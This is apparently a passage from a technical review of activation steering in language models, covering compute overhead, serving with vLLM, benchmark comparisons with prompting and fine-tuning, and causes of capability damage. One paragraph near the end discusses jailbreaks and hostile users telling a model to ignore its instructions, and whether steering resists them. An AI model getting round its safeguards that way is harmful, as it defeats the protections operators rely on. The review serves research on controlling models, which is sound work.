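The developer can add the scaled steering vector αv to the existing bias b, save the sum as the new bias, and run the model as before. A constant shift s to an attention head's output, as in Inference-Time Intervention, also fits into a bias. The model next multiplies the head's output x by a matrix W, and W(x + s) = Wx + Ws, so the shift only adds the constant Ws.

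In GPT-2, the steering vector can be added to an existing bias, so steering requires no extra computation per token. Llama models lack that bias, so the developer would have to add one, which requires one extra addition per token. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the residual stream. Normalisation would change a vector stored in the network's bias, so the vector has to be added afterwards.

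A bias acts on every token in the same way, so many steering methods can't be implemented as one. Contrastive Activation Addition edits only the tokens after the user's prompt, Dr. No edits only the prompt, with a strength that depends on the question, and FLAS computes a different shift for each token. Changing a bias also affects every request the server is processing, so it suits a permanent change better than a setting that users can turn on and off.

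According to *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), a developer can also merge a conceptor matrix C into the attention matrices that come next, which avoids the extra multiplication because W(Cx) = (WC)x. Switching the steering on and off then takes additional memory or computation. In a residual stream, merging C is not quite equivalent to applying it directly, because the feed-forward network and all later layers still receive the original x.

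### Measured delays

Adding a vector at one layer of Gemma-2-2B takes 2,304 additions per token, while the model itself performs about 2.6 billion multiplications. Even methods that need far more computation than this can add little to the total. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes training a small classifier on activations and following its gradient for several steps at each token, which it says takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector. With 10 steps and a classifier of 1,000 hidden units, this would take more than 10,000 operations per activation entry, or about 1% of the model's own computation.

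Delays in practice are often larger than such counts suggest. Jin and colleagues timed several methods on one Nvidia A100 GPU, with one request at a time and 128 generated tokens. The table gives the average times over 10 runs, in milliseconds, for processing the prompt (prefill) and for generating each token.

| Method | Prefill, 2B model | Per token, 2B model | Prefill, 9B model | Per token, 9B model |
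|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Difference of means | 35.9 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 36.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 | 182.3 | 57.9 |
| FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 | 93.6 | 79.5 |

Fixed vectors made the prefill 3% to 5% slower and changed the time per token by about 1% or less. HyperSteer made the prefill 3.54 times as long on the 2B model, because it first has to run its own large network, but it added almost nothing afterwards. FLAS had a faster prefill than HyperSteer but then took 52% longer than the unsteered model on every token, so HyperSteer takes less total time after about four tokens. For a 128-token answer, HyperSteer adds about 4% to the total time and FLAS adds 52%.

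Much of the FLAS delay probably comes from the software. The FLAS network is about the size of one transformer layer and runs three times per token, so it should add roughly 12% more computation on a 26-layer model. Jin and colleagues say they have not optimised the code and expect the overhead to fall to 25–30% on the 2B model, but they have not yet shown this with measurements.

### Why software can matter more than arithmetic

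Researchers usually steer with hooks, functions that the PyTorch library calls after a chosen part of the model runs. Hooks let them edit activations without rewriting the model, but each call takes time.

Miao and colleagues measured how much steering slows a robot-control model running on one Nvidia B200 GPU. Choosing an action took 127 milliseconds without steering. Contrastive Activation Addition added 31.5 milliseconds, a vector from a sparse autoencoder added 30.3, and COAST added 30.9. COAST multiplies by a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, which takes about a thousand times as much arithmetic as adding a vector, but it added about the same delay. Miao and colleagues conclude that the slowdown of roughly 24% is a fixed overhead of the hook, the code that modifies the model's activations as it runs.

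The B200 figure works out at about 3 milliseconds for each of the 10 steps, but elsewhere the paper puts the overhead of steering at under 0.1 milliseconds per step on an A100. Hooks alone may therefore not explain the B200 figure. Timing a hook that does nothing would have tested this directly, but the paper does not include that test.

*Alchemist* (2025) provides better evidence on empty hooks. It describes a system that keeps training a model while the model serves users. The system's hooks made Llama-3.1-8B at most 3% slower per token. Most of that delay came from PyTorch calling the hooks, so it would remain even if the hooks did nothing.

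A research prototype can also be slow because it lacks standard optimisations. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an Nvidia H200 raised the time per question from 6.69 to 9.21 seconds. The steering calculations accounted for only about 0.1 milliseconds of the increase, because the method edits activations only at the three to seven boundaries between reasoning steps. The rest occurred because the prototype did not preserve the KV cache. Adding a vector at every token would have taken 3.4 milliseconds per question, or 0.05% of the original time.

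Dr. No reports that ten questions took 847 milliseconds with steering and 839 without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Setting up the hooks took another 2.9 seconds, but only once per session. The measured overhead of hook-based steering thus ranges from about 1% to 25%, and seems to depend more on the software than on the steering method. Someone choosing a method for its speed should time it in the software they plan to use.

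### Saving time in one place and spending it in another

A steering method can save time on the prompt but use that time to compute the vector. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. A common way to help an agent is to look up written advice from similar past tasks and put it in the prompt. Neural Procedural Memory instead looks up stored activations from past successes and failures and computes a steering vector from them. It then tries several strengths and keeps the largest one that does not shift the model's next-token probabilities too far.

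| Stage (milliseconds) | No memory | Written advice | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up past tasks | – | 13.83 | 13.83 |
| Computing the vector | – | – | 77.42 |
| Testing strengths | – | – | 130.46 |
| Prefill | 63.46 | 279.89 | 71.09 |
| Total | 63.46 | 293.72 | 292.80 |

The prefill was almost four times faster with steering than with written advice, but the total times were within a millisecond of each other. Zhao and colleagues say that steering adds no measurable delay to later tokens, but their table gives no timings beyond the prefill.

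Either approach could be faster if tasks recur. Fixing the steering strength in advance would save 130 milliseconds, and with a ready-made vector, steering would take little more time than the prefill. A server could also cache written advice that it uses often, which would remove most of that approach's prefill time. The measured tie therefore applies to a system that prepares everything from scratch for each task.

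The saving in memory is clearer. For Qwen3-4B, the method stores three activations at each of three layers for every past attempt:

3 × 3 × 2,560 × 2 bytes = 46,080 bytes, or about 46 KB

A single prompt token takes up 147 KB in the KV cache of the same model, so written advice of a few hundred tokens needs far more GPU memory while the agent works. Written advice can take less space on disk, because 46 KB holds more than 7,000 words of plain text and most advice is shorter than that.

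### Serving many users at once

Servers process many requests together, because a GPU can often handle a batch in little more time than a single request. Each user in a batch can have their own steering vector. Suppose the next pass covers five tokens from Ana's new prompt and one token each from the answers the model is writing for Ben and Carla. The activations form a matrix with seven rows, one per token. If the method steers only generated tokens, the server adds nothing to the first five rows, Ben's vector to the sixth and Carla's to the seventh. A thousand single-layer vectors for Gemma-2-2B would take up only 4.6 MB.

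The difficulty is tracking which rows of the batch belong to which request, since the batch changes at every pass. According to its project page, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, the vLLM-Lens plug-in lets users send steering vectors with a request. It then looks up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch.

Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, say that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has no built-in way to modify activations. The vLLM documentation lists a feature for extracting hidden states, but this only reads activations. Their plug-in, vLLM Hook, lets each request set its own vector, layers and strength.

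To run faster, vLLM records a sequence of GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replays it, so the CPU does not have to launch each operation separately. Ordinary PyTorch hooks do not work with these recordings, but the new version of the vLLM Hook plug-in includes the steering step in them. Ko and colleagues say this leaves only a small overhead, though they give no figure. They still advise developers to hook as few parts of the model as possible.

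Larger models may need several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering for models that the DeepSpeed library splits across GPUs. The method adds the steering vector during the normal forward pass, so the model can keep using its KV cache and does not need a second pass.

Steering and caching can also interfere with each other. If a method edits prompt tokens, it changes the keys and values in later layers, so users with different vectors can no longer share the whole cached prompt. Methods that edit only generated tokens do not have this problem. A server may also delete part of its cache and recompute it later. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that with its hooks on vLLM 0.7.3, the recomputed activations lack the steering. Even so, switching from standard research libraries to vLLM cut the running time of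 the paper's experiments from several hours to tens of minutes.

All these options require control over the software that runs the model, so customers of a commercial model can steer it only if the provider offers steering.

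## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

Written prompts are much better than plain steering vectors at getting a topic into the answers of instruction-tuned models, and fine-tuning is usually better too. But steering reduced toxic language more than prompting or fine-tuning did in a study that tested the same methods on both tasks. The models in these comparisons were all open and had at most 14 billion parameters.

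### How AxBench scores a method

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*. They tested 500 concepts in each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models were instruction-tuned, meaning that Google had trained them to follow instructions after training them to predict text.

The concepts are short descriptions, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". They come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists sparse autoencoder features with labels written by language models.

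For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions and worked the concept into each one. Gemma wrote 72 normal answers to other instructions, and these served as negative examples for every concept. The two sets are unpaired because they answer different instructions. Examples for one concept cost about 0.8 cents.

Difference of means used both groups of answers, while fine-tuning used only the positive ones. For the sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues took the feature labelled with the concept and added its direction to the activations. Prompting needed no examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction from the concept's description, telling Gemma to mention the concept even where it seemed out of place. Wu and colleagues then put that instruction before the user's request.

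To test a method, Wu and colleagues had the model answer 10 everyday requests per concept, in up to 128 tokens each. They repeated this at 14 steering strengths, used five of the requests to pick the best strength for that concept, and took the score from the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score of an answer is the harmonic mean

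score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Suppose an answer is fluent and full of the concept but only loosely addresses the request, so that C = 2, I = 1 and F = 2. Its score, the harmonic mean, is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If the answer ignored the request completely, I would be 0 and the score would fall to 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33.

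An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score falls between 0 and 1, a method with a low average has failed outright on most of its answers.

### What the baselines scored

The table gives the average scores. LoReFT, like ReFT-r1, trains small edits to the activations by gradient descent.

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference of means | Sparse autoencoder feature |
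|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest on average, but its lead depended on the size of the model. On Gemma-2-2B it tied with LoReFT. On Gemma-2-9B, which is better at following instructions, its score rose by almost half, while LoRA's fell slightly. The full fine-tuning figures are less certain than the rest because Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts.

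Steering with a difference of means scored 0.239 on average. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency, so at least 76% of the answers must have received a zero for at least one of the three. For sparse autoencoder features, the share was at least 83%.

Increasing the steering strength did not help, because with every method a larger vector made the model worse at following the instruction. The concept rating kept rising with strength in the later layers, but rose and then fell in the earlier ones.

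The same vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at steering. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Difference of means scored highest, at 0.942. A linear classifier scored 0.940, but steering with its direction scored only 0.098 on the 0-to-2 scale. So a direction that separates two groups of texts very accurately may still steer the model poorly. This is a risk for Inference-Time Intervention, which can take its directions from classifiers.

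The ranking's division between steering and fine-tuning is also not clear-cut. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with the fine-tuning methods, but it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so by most definitions it is a form of steering. The high-scoring methods differ from the low-scoring ones mostly in their training. Except for prompting, every method that scored above 0.5 had used gradient descent to make the wanted answers more likely. That training was not enough by itself, since a plain vector trained the same way scored only 0.026.

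GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts and the training answers and then judged the results, which may have helped some methods more than others.

### Were the sparse autoencoder scores too low?

Sparse autoencoder features were also at a disadvantage because if Neuronpedia's label for a feature is wrong, the method steers towards the wrong concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. They tried using the training examples to pick a better feature for each concept, but the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

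Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled the features differently. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They checked which features were active on posts with a given tag, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the sites, the features chosen this way scored close to LoRA on AxBench. When they instead picked 100 features at random and used the Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as the original ones.

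Bad labels therefore explain a good part of the poor result. But the test was easier than AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts after seeing which features matched well. A user who wants a particular topic may find no feature that fits. LoRA is also a weak baseline on this model, scoring about 0.6 against almost 1.1 for prompting. Prompting remained ahead in the new test, and its scores also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in production.

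Their work also raises doubts about the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which gave a concept rating of 0 to several answers that were plainly about the target topic or a closely related one. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates tended to rate some answers more generously than the judge did. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

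### Injection and removal in the same study

AxBench covers only concept injection, and only in instruction-tuned models. Macocco and colleagues added concept removal and tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion.

For injection, they chose 60 everyday concepts: ten categories, such as vegetables and vehicles, and five members of each. Mistral-7B, another open model, wrote 400 sentences about each concept, some of them facts and some very short stories. The five methods used this material as follows:

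- Prompting ignored the sentences and put a line such as "You are an expert of carrots" before the request.
- LoRA fine-tuning trained on the 400 sentences.
- Contrastive Activation Addition subtracted activations on sentences about other concepts from activations on the target sentences. Macocco and colleagues applied it to the output of every attention layer, whereas the original method edits the residual stream at one layer.
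- Inference-Time Intervention trained classifiers on the same two groups of sentences.
- Linear-AcT, a transport method, learned to rescale and shift the activations so that those from the other sentences resembled those from the target sentences.

Macocco and colleagues then gave the models short, open requests such as "Tell a story" or "Describe a place", and collected 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept.

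The test of removing toxicity used prompts designed to provoke toxic language. The steering methods learned from toxic and harmless texts, and LoRA learned from harmless replies to toxic prompts. The prompting condition added an instruction to be polite, ethical or kind.

The judge model, OLMo2, agreed with the researchers' ratings much better on concepts than on instruction following. Its agreement on toxicity was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.82 on a shared set of 30 texts, so the judge was about as reliable as another person on concepts and toxicity. It gave 72% of continuations the top score for instruction following, so its ratings could hide moderate losses in that ability.

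### Base models lose fluency, and instruction-tuned models resist

In base models, whenever a steering method succeeded in injecting a concept, fluency and instruction following dropped sharply. Much of the loss came from repetition. For example, when Linear-AcT steered SmolLM3 toward "carrot", the model repeatedly produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, Contrastive Activation Addition best balanced injecting the concept with preserving fluency and instruction following.

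Prompting and LoRA made models include the concept more reliably than steering did, and the text stayed fluent. LoRA also made models copy the style of their training sentences, so a small Qwen model asked to tell a myth began an ornate tale about a lone carrot in the dark.

Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, remained fluent and kept following the request, but steering barely raised the concept above its level in the unsteered model. Most steered answers were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. For example, when asked to imagine a world, a model described one in detail but left out the concept. This matters because the chatbots that people want to customise are instruction-tuned.

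It is hard to say how much of this resistance comes from instruction tuning, because the set-up may have weakened the vectors. Macocco and colleagues describe a small search for good LoRA settings but none for steering strength. In AxBench, the best strength varied by concept, and stronger steering made instruction-tuned Gemma models express the concept more but follow instructions less well. Too low a strength would produce fluent answers that don't mention carrots, which is what Macocco and colleagues saw.

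The source of the vectors may also matter. For instruction-tuned models, Macocco and colleagues placed each training sentence after the request "Tell me something", which doesn't mention the concept, so the steering signal had to come from text in which the concept had already appeared. Ye and colleagues found that vectors from answers alone steered worst, and that much simpler additions could work well on instruction-tuned models when the prompt contained the signal. Nobody has yet compared the base and instruction-tuned versions using vectors of that kind.

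### Steering did better at removing toxicity

The ranking reversed for toxicity. All three steering methods reduced it more than prompting or LoRA did, often by a clear margin. Steering also usually made the instruction-tuned models at least a little less toxic.

One possible reason is that the steering methods used examples of toxic text to steer the model away from it, while LoRA was trained only on harmless replies. With prompting, the user's message may have worked against the instruction to avoid toxic text. Macocco and colleagues did not test either explanation.

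The result also lacks a check on text quality. The judge rated only toxicity and was instructed to ignore coherence and relevance. The fluency scores come from the injection experiments, and the judge's safety training often prevented it from rating instruction following for the toxic prompts. A model that produced only harmless repetition would therefore have scored well. This could have happened, since Rodríguez and colleagues saw toxicity almost vanish in a model whose general ability had collapsed. Steering probably removes toxicity better than a one-line instruction to be kind, but this experiment does not show how well it preserves text quality.

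### Why perplexity missed the damage

Macocco and colleagues compared the judge's fluency ratings with perplexity and with the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. They used 48 averages, one for each combination of model version and method, including unsteered models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the averages in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0 between fluency and perplexity and 0.81 between fluency and the type-token ratio.

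Some of the example texts show what went wrong. Concept similarity in the table measures injection with little compute, by comparing the meaning of a text with the word "carrot". The ratios in the last column were calculated for this report from the texts, ignoring capitalization.

| Text | Perplexity | Concept similarity | Distinct words / all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.600 | 3/18 = 0.17 |
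| Two plain sentences of facts about carrots | 5.15 | 0.542 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.224 | 19/21 = 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity of the four, and a grammatical but surprising question has the highest. Fluent text can therefore have a medium or high perplexity, and nonsense a low one. Perplexity could still carry information despite a rank correlation of 0, because a rank correlation can't detect a pattern in which both very low and very high values are suspect. But with a correlation of 0, a low perplexity doesn't show that a paper's steered text is fluent.

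Across the averages, concept similarity correlated with the judge's concept ratings at 0.97, and a toxicity classifier correlated with the judge's toxicity ratings at 0.96. Both are far cheaper to run than a large judge model. However, they measure only whether the steering took effect, so text that repeats "carrot" scores higher on concept similarity than a sensible paragraph.

The type-token ratio worked well here because the damage was mostly crude repetition, but Macocco and colleagues warn that it may miss subtler losses from better steering methods. A correlation across 48 averages is also weak evidence of how well the ratio would sort individual answers.

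### How far the results reach

The removal test used simple prompts, and Macocco and colleagues note that automatic prompt optimisation might do better. They tested removal only on toxicity, which has large labelled datasets and reliable classifiers. Steering may be less successful at suppressing a political slant or a false belief. The concepts in the injection test were all concrete nouns or familiar categories such as colours and school subjects, so the study provides little evidence about personality or writing style.

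Evidence is mixed on whether steering becomes less effective as models grow. In the Qwen family, it did so between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, while prompting improved. In AxBench, steering with a difference of means showed no such decline, scoring 0.297 at the best layer of the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.322 at the best layer of the 9-billion one. Neither study shows how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would respond.

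The largest omission from Macocco and colleagues' comparison is steering methods trained on the desired answers. Two such methods have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench with instruction-tuned models. On Gemma-2-9B, Jin and colleagues' FLAS scored 1.113, against 1.091 for prompting, on concepts absent from its training data. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports 1.120 against 1.075 on the same model for an edit that imitates the effect of a prompt.

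Steering can therefore work on instruction-tuned models, although plain vectors and simple transport maps failed in the tests by Macocco and colleagues, and a difference of means did badly in AxBench. The newer methods rely on gradient training with many example answers, so they lose part of what made steering attractive. They also beat prompting by only small margins on the larger Gemma, and AxBench does not test removal.

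### Choosing a method

If a developer controls the prompt and wants the model to discuss something or adopt a role, a written instruction is the obvious starting point. It needs no training data, and it gained the most from larger models in both studies. Adding steering to the prompt can still help. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four instruction-tuned models on formatting rules, such as dividing an answer into a set number of sections. The models obeyed 62% to 86% of the time with a prompt alone, and 83% to 93% of the time with a prompt and a trained edit at one layer, though coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100. Adding a simpler method based on a difference of means raised accuracy by 1 to 12 points. To remove a behavior, steering is worth testing early, as long as somebody also reads the output.

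The choice is harder when an attacker writes part of the prompt. A hostile user can tell a model to ignore its instructions but cannot remove a steering vector. Wu and colleagues name jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as a weakness of both prompting and fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte make a similar point about prompts and cite other work for the claim that steering is more robust. None of these comparisons tested steering against an attacker who knew about it. The closest evidence is the toxicity experiment, which used hostile prompts fixed in advance. A user's text still affects the activations to which the vector is added, and in earlier tests of Contrastive Activation Addition, changing the instructions could weaken the method's effect, so steering is best treated as one safeguard among several.

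The main argument for steering over a long prompt is that steering vectors take up far less memory than a cached instruction. If the wanted behaviour takes pages to describe, it may be worth training an edit that imitates the prompt. These studies don't show whether steering holds up better than an instruction over a long conversation. AxBench limited answers to 128 tokens, and the longest test by Macocco and colleagues was a spot check at 300.

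Customers who reach a model only through an API usually cannot steer it, but they can write a better prompt or, where the provider sells it, pay for fine-tuning. Current evidence suggests that they lose little by not steering when they want to inject a concept. To remove a concept, they can add a filter that checks the model's answers before anyone sees them, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

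## Why does steering damage other abilities, and what limits the damage?

Steering harms a model's other abilities for four main reasons. The edit can be too strong, push activations outside their range in training, draw attention away from important tokens, or change text that needed no change. Increasing the steering strength also makes the other three problems worse. Several newer methods damage abilities much less than a plain vector does, though most need extra neutral text or another setting to tune.

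### Too much strength

Adding a steering vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, and the steering strength α sets how far the probabilities move. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed this for a difference of means in a simplified model. Their model turns a single activation straight into next-token probabilities and has learned its training data perfectly. For each token z, they compute

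M(z) = (average of log p(z | c) over positive contexts c) − (the same average over negative contexts)

M is high for tokens that are typical of the wanted text. It follows that steering multiplies each token's original probability p(z) by a factor that depends on M, then rescales so that the total is 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ_k p(k) e^(αM(k))

Suppose a model is about to describe the weather, has only three words to choose from, and receives a vector for joy. The formula gives these probabilities:

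| Strength α | "joyful" (M = 2) | "pleasant" (M = 1) | "cloudy" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

As steering strength increases, "pleasant" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "joyful" replaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of every token rises and then falls in this way, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. A moderate strength therefore gives a varied vocabulary on the target topic, while a high strength leaves only a few words, which may be why strongly steered models so often repeat themselves.

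The same model gives a formula for the damage to ordinary text. Its measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that really comes next, whose exponential is perplexity. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The increase in cross-entropy has no linear term in α because training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum, where the curve is flat. A very small edit therefore adds almost nothing, but doubling its strength roughly quadruples the increase. In the weather example the variance is 0.118, so a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.0006 to the cross-entropy and a strength of 0.2 adds about 0.0025.

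Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy plotted against steering strength formed the predicted U-shape around zero in every model. The concept's presence in the output mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions were cases where a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

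One suggested way to choose the steering strength α is to first find the largest value at which the output does not collapse. A developer can then search up to that value for the one that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping cross-entropy under a set limit. This narrows the search, but any single value is still a compromise because the best strength differs between prompts.

### Activations outside the usual range

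A transformer has more layers and more steps than the simplified model, but its behaviour under extreme steering is easy to state. It normalises the final activation before computing token scores, so as α grows, the scores approach

W · normalise(v)

where W is the output matrix. The prompt no longer appears in the formula. With a large enough α the model gives the same probabilities whatever the user wrote, which is why cross-entropy stopped rising at high strengths in the experiments and levelled off.

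Well before that point, the edited activation no longer resembles anything the later layers were trained on. If an activation has length 10 and the scaled vector αv, at right angles to it, also has length 10, the cosine similarity between the edited and original activations is 0.71. If αv has length 50, the similarity falls to 0.20, and the next layer receives mostly the steering vector. Nothing in training ensures that the layer will respond sensibly to such an input.

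This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Increasing α makes the edit stronger and also moves activations further from ordinary ones, so we cannot tell which causes the damage by varying α alone. A better test is to change the direction of activations while keeping their normal length, as the rotation methods below do.

### Disturbed attention

In each attention head, the current token has a query vector q, and every token it can look back at has a key vector k. The head scores token j by

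s_j = q · k_j / √d

where d is the number of entries in q, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds αv to the query. The new score is

s_j + α (v · k_j) / √d

Adding the same amount to every score would leave the softmax weights unchanged, so only differences matter. Between tokens i and j, steering changes the gap in scores by

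α v · (k_i − k_j) / √d

Suppose that in a maths problem, an attention head's score is 3 for the price "$15" and 0 for the word "the". If these were the only two tokens, 95% of the head's attention would go to the price. A steering vector that narrows the gap between the scores from 3 to 0.5 cuts that share to 62%.

Luo and colleagues define an attention head's focus set as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of its attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, the focus set contained fewer than 30. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking at strength 4 and compared attention before and after steering for every head and generated token. In 31% of these comparisons, at least 10 percentage points of attention moved from the focus set to other tokens.

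On 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K test, steering at strength 5 lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11 answers, the steered model wrongly claimed that the problem left out necessary information, which the unsteered model never did. For example, one problem stated that a pizza delivery costs $15, but the steered model replied that it could not solve the problem without the cost of the pizza. Such claims explain at most about half of the drop in accuracy, so other errors must have increased too.

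The formulas cover only steering applied to queries. A vector added to the residual stream affects queries, keys, values and the feed-forward networks, so no single term describes its effect on attention.

### Steering text that needs no steering

A fixed vector acts on every request. If one request in a hundred would have led to an insult, a vector meant to prevent insults also alters the other 99 answers for no benefit.

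Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, show this using sentences about bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic text. They built vectors that push a model from such sentences towards refusals, then gave it the opening words "Once upon a time". The unsteered model began a tale about an old man who lived in a forest. When steered with Contrastive Activation Addition, the model wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class, as if in a programming tutorial. A method that detected that the prompt had nothing to do with bananas could have avoided steering the model here.

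### What a broad evaluation found

Most steering papers check one or two abilities. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced a suite called SteerScope and used it to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It has 15 measures:

- One rates how clearly the target concept appears.
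- Eleven look for side effects on fluency, relevance to the request, exact instruction following, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.
- Three cover transfer to other languages, the amount of training data needed, and sensitivity to which examples the data contain.

Yang and colleagues divide each side effect by the range of its scale and average the eleven results into a composite score. A score of 0.10 means that the model lost 10% of the range on average across the eleven measures.

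Among methods with an adjustable strength, stronger expression of the concept generally came with larger side effects. No steering method expressed the concept more than a written prompt did without also causing larger side effects. The method that came closest to the prompt's performance was the edit by Heyman and Vandeputte that imitates a prompt, applied at all layers. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Methods that learn from example answers by gradient descent generally did better than those that compute a direction from activations.

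The result depends little on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no method expressed the concept more than prompting while also doing less damage. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. This does not show that prompting is best, because the imitation edit expresses the concept more, though it also does more damage. A user who needs a very strong effect might still choose it.

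The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, with English before the slash and the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after it. All ratings run from 0 to 2. The random control is a difference of means between two groups of examples with shuffled labels.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
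| Prompt-imitating edit, all layers | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| FLAS | 1.15 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.31 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| Spherical Steering (rotation) | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| AUSteer (few entries) | −0.01 / 0.00 | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
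| Random control | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.02 |

Steering vectors mostly kept their effect in languages other than English but did more damage there, which a test in English alone would not have shown. A difference-of-means vector, for instance, reduced relevance nearly twice as much in other languages as in English.

The comparison slightly disadvantages plain vectors. Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20 because some of the trained methods were built for that layer. In AxBench, a difference of means scored much better at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma than at layer 20.

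On the smaller Gemma, some vectors applied at low strength slightly improved accuracy on MMLU, which was used to measure side effects. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so they must have contained something relevant to the test in addition to the intended concept. This is consistent with the cross-entropy result, because a model can get worse at predicting ordinary text while its score on one test improves.

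Overlap between concepts is a particular safety concern. SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, covers nine areas of safety behaviour and measures how steering one changes the others. Other studies, cited by Yang and colleagues, have found that steering can change a model's bias, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues also ranked steering methods on the larger Gemma by how often they made the model refuse harmless requests. This ranking had little or negative correlation with most of their other rankings. Good scores for knowledge and fluency are therefore weak evidence that a method hasn't made the model too quick to refuse.

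### Four remedies on the same model

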